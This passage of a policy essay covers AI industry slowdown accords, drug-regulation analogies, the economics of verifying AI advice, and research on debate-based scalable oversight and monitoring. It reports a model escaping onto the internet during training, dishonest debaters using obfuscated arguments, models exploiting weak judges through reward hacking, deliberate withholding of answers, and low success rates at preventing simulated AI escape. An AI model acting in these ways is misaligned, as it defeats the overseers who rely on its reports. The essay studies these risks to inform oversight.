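Musk's version would let companies keep relying on those capabilities themselves, where outsiders would be least able to see it. This reliance seems to be growing quickly. Axios reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code by June. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That measure uses ratings made by Anthropic's own models, so outsiders are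 relying on company figures that depend partly on Claude's judgment.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies broke competition law by agreeing to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. If the harm from racing is small, they are right that an agreement would only give customers worse products, but if it is large, the agreement they object to would resolve the companies' dilemma.

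Governments weren't eager to help either. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

Trump and the heads of six companies instead signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. Companies that signed are expected to have internal controls, a team to test them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore choose its own auditor and how it is tested.

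The signatories have since agreed on deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring auditors and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That is progress, but the accord still has no penalty for a company that misses them.

Two companies have also briefly paused or delayed training on their own. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of them got onto the internet during training, and resumed 11 days later. It admits that the pause made it less competitive, Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) reports. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had prompted it. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on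 superintelligence* (2026). So unilateral restraint is possible, at least for leading companies and for weeks at a time.

Amodei now wants Congress to make restraint compulsory. In a second essay on 30 November, he suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government be able to block training or releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The waiting period resembles a temporary blanket rule inside the laboratory, because it would give people time to examine a model before they depend on its research judgment. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president proposed limits on how far AI may surpass humans, but Infobae points out that they specified no number, deadline or enforcer.

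In the two-firm illustration, both firms would vote for a rule that bound them equally if the harm were 3, because 0 is better than −1, but against it if the harm were 1, because 3 is better than 0. So when developers ask for a binding rule, that is some evidence that they think the harm is large.

A less flattering explanation is that Amodei's plan serves Anthropic's interests. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", Ya Libnan reports, because large companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was already winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Both explanations may be true, but Anthropic's six-week delay counts slightly against the cynical one, since a company that only wanted to burden its rivals had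 no need to hold itself back first.

A vote among the firms would also leave out everybody else. If most of the harm fell on the public, the firms might all oppose a rule that the public needed.

### What drug approval needed

Drug companies compete fiercely, yet in the United States they must produce evidence before they sell a new drug. This requirement came from legislation rather than voluntary promises. In 1937 a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid killed more than 100 people. No law had required the company that sold it to test it for safety, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the stock only because the company had mislabelled it as an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol. A 1938 law then required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

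The law still had a gap, because companies could give doctors unapproved drugs as an experiment. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the evidence of its safety was too weak. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in countries that had allowed it. But the company seeking approval had already given tablets to more than a thousand American doctors this way. In 1962 Congress strengthened the FDA's control over such experiments and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. AI developers' use of unreleased models is a similar gap, and Amodei's waiting period would partly close it.

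The FDA can refuse approval, inspect factories and trial records, and have drugs seized. Executives who break the law can go to prison. There is also a reward for obeying, because a company that pays for the trials gets several years in which competitors can't sell copies, so a careful company doesn't simply lose its market to a careless one.

Much of this would be hard to copy for advice. Inspectors can see a company packaging and selling a drug, but a manager can follow a recommendation without telling anybody. Even drug law mostly controls what companies sell rather than what doctors believe, and American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a use the FDA never approved.

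Drug companies can also satisfy the law by running a trial, but no one can run one in time for uncheckable advice. An agency could license the adviser instead, as governments license doctors, but relying on a licensed adviser would still break the blanket rule.

The harm from a bad drug also falls mainly on the people who take it. When the United States kept thalidomide off the market, it protected most American children even though other countries sold the drug. A country that refuses an AI's uncheckable advice on military strategy has no such protection if a rival follows similar advice and starts a war by mistake.

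## Deciding how much to spend on verification

One argument for the blanket rule is that it would push people to find better ways to check advice. A government that refuses all uncheckable advice gets no benefit from that advice, so it has more to gain from a new way to check it than a government that already follows it.

An invented example shows what is wrong with this argument. Suppose each piece of advice is 90 per cent likely to be good, good advice brings 1 unit of benefit, and bad advice does 2 units of harm. A government that follows all the advice gains 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 units per piece on average, and a government that refuses it all gains nothing. If both are then given a perfect check for free, they can follow only the good advice, and each gains 0.9. The check is therefore worth 0.9 to the government that used to refuse all the advice, but only 0.2 to the one that used to follow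 it all.

The difference, 0.7, is exactly the loss that the blanket rule caused the government that refused. The argument therefore includes this loss in the benefit of the check. Following the rule makes a check more valuable, but that is no reason to adopt the rule.

The rule can even lead people to buy checks they would be better off without. If the perfect check costs 0.5 per piece, the refusing government will buy it and end up with 0.4, while the other government will skip it and keep its 0.7.

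The rule makes no difference where following the advice would lose money. If bad advice cost 20 rather than 2, following all the advice would lose 1.1 per piece on average. A sensible government would then refuse it with or without the rule, and a perfect check would be worth 0.9 in either case. The rule therefore raises the value of a check only where following the advice would have made money. People should act on that higher value only if they have a separate reason to keep the rule in those cases, such as thinking that 90 per cent is an overestimate or that a firm commitment to ignore advice deters manipulation.

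### Whether an imperfect check is enough

Suppose a check passes all the good advice and half the bad. Anyone who follows only what passes gains 0.9 − (0.05 × 2) = 0.8. The check is worth 0.8 to a refuser and 0.1 to a follower, so the difference is still 0.7.

But a refuser gets the 0.8 only if she treats advice that has passed the check as checked. That advice is about 94.7 per cent likely to be good, which doesn't establish that it is right, so a strict refuser would have to refuse it and the check would be no use to her. If she accepts advice that is 94.7 per cent likely to be good, she has to explain why she would refuse unchecked advice from a system that is right 95 per cent of the time.

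Her best answer is that a check doesn't rely on the adviser's good faith. This is true only if the adviser can't predict which bad advice will pass. If it can, following the advice that passes gains only 0.7, the same as following all of it. It seems reasonable to count advice as checked when the check's error rate is low enough for the decision and would stay that low even if the adviser tried to beat the check. The blanket rule then needs a maximum error rate, which should depend on the stakes.

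*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a person's check by how often it passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in doing it. Repeating a check can reduce the false passes. If each round independently passed half the bad advice, only one bad piece in 32 would survive five rounds. But if the person wrongly rejected good advice in 2 per cent of rounds, five rounds would reject almost 10 per cent of it.

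The table gives average results per piece of advice, and its last row describes a check that is too strict.

| Check | Refuser's result | Follower's result | Worth to refuser | Worth to follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.70 | | |
| Perfect | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Passes all the good and half the bad | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Passes half the good and none of the bad | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0 |

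Advice that fails the strict check is still 82 per cent likely to be good. That is above the break-even point of 67 per cent, so a follower should ignore the result. A refuser should use the check, but she still gives up 0.25 per piece.

How much to spend also depends on how many people can share a method. Suppose a perfect check costs 1,000 units to invent and nothing to use. A ministry that follows uncheckable advice on 80 decisions a year would gain 16 units a year from the check and take more than sixty years to recover the cost, while one that refuses such advice would gain 72 a year and take about fourteen years. If fifty countries shared the check, they would recover the cost in fifteen months, even if they all followed uncheckable advice. In this example, sharing the cost strengthens the case for verification much more than adopting the blanket rule does.

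### Debate between AI systems

Much of the research on scalable oversight is about debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. Developers can reward the winner during training. Researchers hope that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one when the opponent is looking for mistakes.

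Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a debate about a complicated change to a program.

1. One system writes the change, and the other claims that a particular function gives the wrong result for a certain input.
2. The author goes through the function step by step to show that the result is right.
3. The critic picks out one step, which uses code from a shared library, and says that the library does not behave as the author claims.
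4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the company runs a different version.

A human judge can now look up which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the change. A debate about the two antibiotics might similarly narrow to how often one region's hospitals used a reserve drug last year, which an official could find out.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that the judge may need to read very little. Suppose a system claims to know the result of a calculation with a million steps, each of which combines two binary digits into one. The system writes down the result of every step, and its opponent points to one it says is wrong. The judge needs to read about 20 binary digits to identify the step, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million, and three more for the step's two inputs and claimed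 result. If the calculation were a thousand times longer, the judge would need to read only ten more digits.

This proof assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that the debaters have unlimited ability, so the opponent can always find a wrong step if there is one.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Real debaters can't always find the wrong step in an argument. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. A dishonest system might divide its case for withdrawing the antibiotics into 500 claims, knowing that at least one is false but not which. Its opponent may also be sure that the argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it. If the judge sides with the dishonest system, a false argument wins. But if the judge accepts "there must be a mistake somewhere" as an objection, an opponent can use it to defeat any long argument that is true.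 Barnes ran into this problem in experiments with human debaters.

One solution is to make debaters write down their whole argument in a form that people can judge. For the program, they would have to document why every piece of the code works, which would use up most of the time that debate was supposed to save.

Prover-estimator debate is meant to keep the saving by giving the two systems different jobs. The prover, Alice, defends a claim, and the estimator, Bob, says how likely claims are to be true.

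1. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each.
3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on the claim she picked until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the judge decides in each round whether Bob's new probabilities fit the one he gave for the larger claim. Alice gains points if they are inconsistent in the direction she predicted and loses points if she predicted wrongly. Bob's score is the opposite of hers. Each round is worth more than all the earlier ones combined, for example 3, 9 and then 27 points.

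Suppose Alice's claim is true and Bob dishonestly gives it a low probability. To stay consistent, he has to keep giving low probabilities to true claims as the debate goes on. Eventually he either tells the truth and contradicts himself, or reaches a claim that the human judge can see is true. Alice then wins a round that outweighs all her earlier losses.

Now suppose Alice has made a false argument and neither of them can find the flaw. Bob can still choose probabilities that Alice can't tell apart from the true ones, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Her guesses about his mistakes are then no better than coin tosses, so she scores about zero on average, less than she could have scored by being honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can do this without much more computing power than Alice.

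The main limitation is that Alice can be sure of winning with a true claim only if she has a stable argument for it, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the main one. An argument that needs 50 independent claims to be true, like the antibiotic recommendation in the earlier example, isn't stable. If Bob rates each claim at 98 per cent rather than 99, the chance that all are true falls from 61 to 36 per cent. An argument from many independent pieces of evidence is more stable, because its conclusion can still hold if a few of them are wrong. If Alice has no stable argument, the method rejects her claim even if it is true, so a refuser who relied on it would still give up some good advice, as with the strict check in the table.

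An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability wrongly. The corrected version appeared in July 2026.

In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes praised the mathematics but doubted that it made obfuscated arguments much less serious in practice. She pointed out that the stability condition rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. Irving added that the estimator must know what the prover knows. If Alice were a much stronger system than Bob, she could make arguments that he couldn't defend against. Human judges are another weak point. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists systematic human error among the open problems for debate.

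One attempt to train models through debate failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had two copies of a language model debate questions about long reading passages. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or stopped exchanging useful information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory and how models learn, but the models had only about a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about much more capable ones.

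### What human judges gain from debate

Experimenters usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer and is wrong about half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate between two copies of GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. People who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when the single adviser argued for a false one.

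*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) explains that a person who hears no contrary evidence can't tell whether there is none or the adviser is hiding it. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to present any that exists.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Across five experiments, 507 human judges chose between a true statement and a false one. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser produced no improvement. A weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy most, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

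These are real improvements, but guessing between two statements would be right half the time. Suppose the health ministry's advice is 90 per cent likely to be good, and judges recognise good and bad advice equally well. If judges who are right 57.6 per cent of the time reject a piece of advice, it is still 87 per cent likely to be good. With the values used earlier in this section, a follower should ignore the rejection. Judges would have to be right about 82 per cent of the time before their rejection should change her mind, and she shouldn't pay for a check that can't change her decision. Weaker judges can still help when the adviser is less reliable. If the advice were good only half the time, following all of it would lose on average, but following only the advice accepted by judges who were right 70.1 per cent of the time would gain slightly.

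Barnes has called for a similar standard in research. She wants experiments in which well-trained judges study a debate closely, to test whether debate gets the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

Debate also leaves room for rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in detective stories. Some versions kept the same evidence but had one side use jargon, padding, fallacies or an early framing of the case to sway the reader. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The experimenters had kept only tricks that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so a typical trick may have a smaller effect. *Collaborative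 Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests reducing this risk by having AI systems work together to narrow a disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify.

### Weaker AI judges and wider gaps in ability

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker AI systems to do some of the judging. Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they tested this. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

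*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. A strong model proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to show that this pattern holds generally.

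Further rounds of argument made no difference, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit. A ministry with a limited budget could therefore pay for one critique of every recommendation before paying for a long debate about a few of them. It should also test the judge, because a critic can identify the flaw and still lose. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), 11 of the 12 failures examined on one reasoning task came from logical errors by the judge, and the losing debater had often pointed out the mistake.

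The most encouraging recent result comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They used the right answers only to measure progress. When they rewarded the model just for convincing the judge, it learned to exploit the judge's errors, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. When they also trained it to criticise solutions, as in a debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level for much longer. A model trained on the right answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap in peak accuracy.

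A gain of two percentage points is small. It matters more that accuracy lasted, because when nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. The method did need a limit on the length of critiques. Without one, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. A cap of up to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain real mistakes.

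Even a good debate method would need other safeguards. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) says that developers would need evidence that a model isn't deliberately withholding better answers during training, since training can't reward an answer the model never gives.

Nobody has tested these methods with a system far more capable than its human judges, but Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the gap in capability grows. They measured general ability in Elo points, the chess rating scale on which a player 400 points ahead is expected to win ten games out of eleven. They had AI models of different ability play four games that each pit a supervisor against another system. From the results, they calculated how well oversight would work in a chain where each trusted system checks a somewhat stronger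 one, which then becomes the next supervisor.

| Supervisor's task | Success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the secret killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Spotting a deliberate flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a simulation | 9.4% |

The chance of success falls further as the supervised systems get stronger. A chain of supervisors, such as a series of AI systems that each grade their successors, helps only if every supervisor in it succeeds. Debate did best, and stronger judges did better at it while stronger debaters did not get better at misleading them. But debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent is only slightly better than the 50 per cent a judge would get by guessing between two answers.

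The models are now old, and the games were also much simpler than real oversight. For example, the deliberate flaws in the code were often obvious to humans. These figures are a reason to expect checking to get harder as advisers improve, and to keep measuring how hard it is, but we can't use them to predict how well people would oversee a particular superhuman adviser. According to a transcript of his talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau of UK AISI has said that existing methods are inadequate even if the systems aren't trying to deceive anyone.

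### Consistency checks, proofs and teaching

A cheaper way to find some mistakes is to look for answers that can't all be right, which doesn't require anyone to know the correct one. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) did this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. A chess program gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse, which is impossible. An AI judge denied a defendant bail, then granted it when the experimenters added a serious crime to his history.

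The ministry could use this method immediately by asking its system how many people will die of resistant infections over ten, twenty and thirty years, and rejecting the forecasts if the total fell over a longer period. But passing such tests is weak evidence that an answer is right, because an adviser can be consistently wrong, and a capable liar would keep its answers consistent. Consistency checks are worth doing first mainly because they cost so little.

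Machine-checked proof, which many of the OpenAI manuscripts still lack, gives much more certainty but covers much less. The ministry could pay for a proof that its forecasting program carries out the published model correctly, or that withdrawal slows resistance if certain assumptions about how bacteria spread are true. No proof could show that real bacteria spread that way, so the ministry would still have to test those assumptions, but it could spend its whole laboratory budget on them.

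People could also try to learn what the system knows. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract new chess concepts from AlphaZero. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. This suggests that people, or at least the best players in the world, can learn some of what a superhuman system knows.

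If teaching worked for antibiotics, the ministry's experts could assess a recommendation themselves and use what they had learned in later decisions. However, people can learn to agree with an AI without learning something true. A grandmaster can check whether a new idea wins games, and an epidemiologist can test one against last winter's infections. A philosopher who has learned to share an AI's intuitions about population ethics has no such test, and might only have been persuaded.

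The ministry can also save money by choosing an adviser that is easy to check. *READY or Not* (2026) treats human review as a cost that organisations should measure. In one of its comparisons, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), two AI systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review for 39.2 per cent of its work and the other for 29.6 per cent. Over 1,000 tasks, the second system would need 96 fewer reviews.

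### Whether checking with AI only moves the trust

Most of these methods use one AI system to check another, so people may end up trusting the checker instead of the adviser. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) raises this objection to AI monitors, which face the same risks as the systems they monitor. The finding that models from different companies share many mistakes makes the objection more serious.

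The objection is only partly right, because people need to trust an AI critic much less when it finds a flaw in the advice than when it finds none. If the critic says that the company runs a different version of a library, a person can look it up, whatever the critic's motives. But if it reports no flaws, people often have to trust that it looked properly and would have told them about any it found.

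People can test a critic by planting flaws for it to find. If it finds 95 out of 100 and then reports none in a new recommendation, that is decent evidence that the recommendation has no flaws of a similar kind. It is much weaker evidence against flaws that both systems are too limited to see or that the critic deliberately hides. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* sets a higher goal, in which people use AI systems as tools until they fully understand why an answer is right. An answer checked that way would satisfy even the strict version of the blanket rule, but the experiments so far are far from achieving this.

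Having a human sign off on the AI's check isn't enough by itself. *READY or Not* warns that compulsory human oversight gives false assurance when the reviewers can't do the checking. If a ministry pays officials to approve critiques they don't understand, it gets very little verification for its money.

### Questions that may never become checkable

Some questions may stay uncheckable however much people spend. Dai thinks solving metaphilosophy could take decades and may be impossible. Debate can reduce an argument in population ethics to its simplest premises, but the judge can then rely only on personal reactions to them. If people share a mistaken intuition, both debaters will do best by appealing to it.

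Spending on verification can still provide part of an answer. Suppose an AI prefers a small, very happy population to a vast, barely happy one, but reverses its view when someone describes the two in the opposite order. People can reject its advice without knowing which population is better. They can also pay someone to check an argument's logic. Such checks may eliminate many bad answers but still leave several internally consistent theories that contradict each other.

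A verification budget should therefore take into account how likely each method is to work. In the illustration, a research project with a 90 per cent chance of producing a perfect check on drug advice is worth 0.81 per piece of advice to a refuser, while one with a 5 per cent chance of producing a perfect check on moral advice is worth 0.045. The moral project could still deserve the money if each answer mattered much more, but refusing both kinds of advice isn't enough to justify funding it.

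This is a problem for anyone who defends the blanket rule as a temporary measure until researchers develop better checks. If they never develop a check on moral advice, the rule forbids that advice permanently. The rule's defenders should say in advance how long they would wait and what they would do if the research failed.

### A rule that nobody expects to last

A company deciding whether to pay for a five-year research project will ask whether the rule will still exist when the project ends. Suppose a perfect check is worth 0.9 per piece of advice if the rule survives and 0.2 if it collapses, and the company puts the chance of collapse at 80 per cent. The check is then worth (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.34 on average. If the check costs 0.5 per piece, the company won't pay. It would pay only if it put the chance of collapse below about 57 per cent.

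A company can also skip checks it could afford. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes how much oversight of AI an organisation can do from how much it does, since costs and time pressure can lead it to do less than it could. A rule would do little to change this if companies expect to break it without being noticed.

Governments can raise demand for verification without the blanket rule, though. If half the loss from bad advice falls on other people, a perfect check is worth 0.1 per piece of advice to a company that follows the advice, but 0.2 to society. Liability or a subsidy could make up the difference. Governments could also fund verification methods that many companies would use but none would fund alone.

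Better checks would also make the rule easier to keep. Without a check, a government that obeys the rule gives up 0.7 on each piece of advice and has a strong reason to break it. With a perfect check, or one that passes all the good advice and half the bad, the government gives up nothing, as long as advice that passes counts as checked. A government that wants the rule to last should therefore fund checks first on the questions where its rivals would gain most by breaking it.
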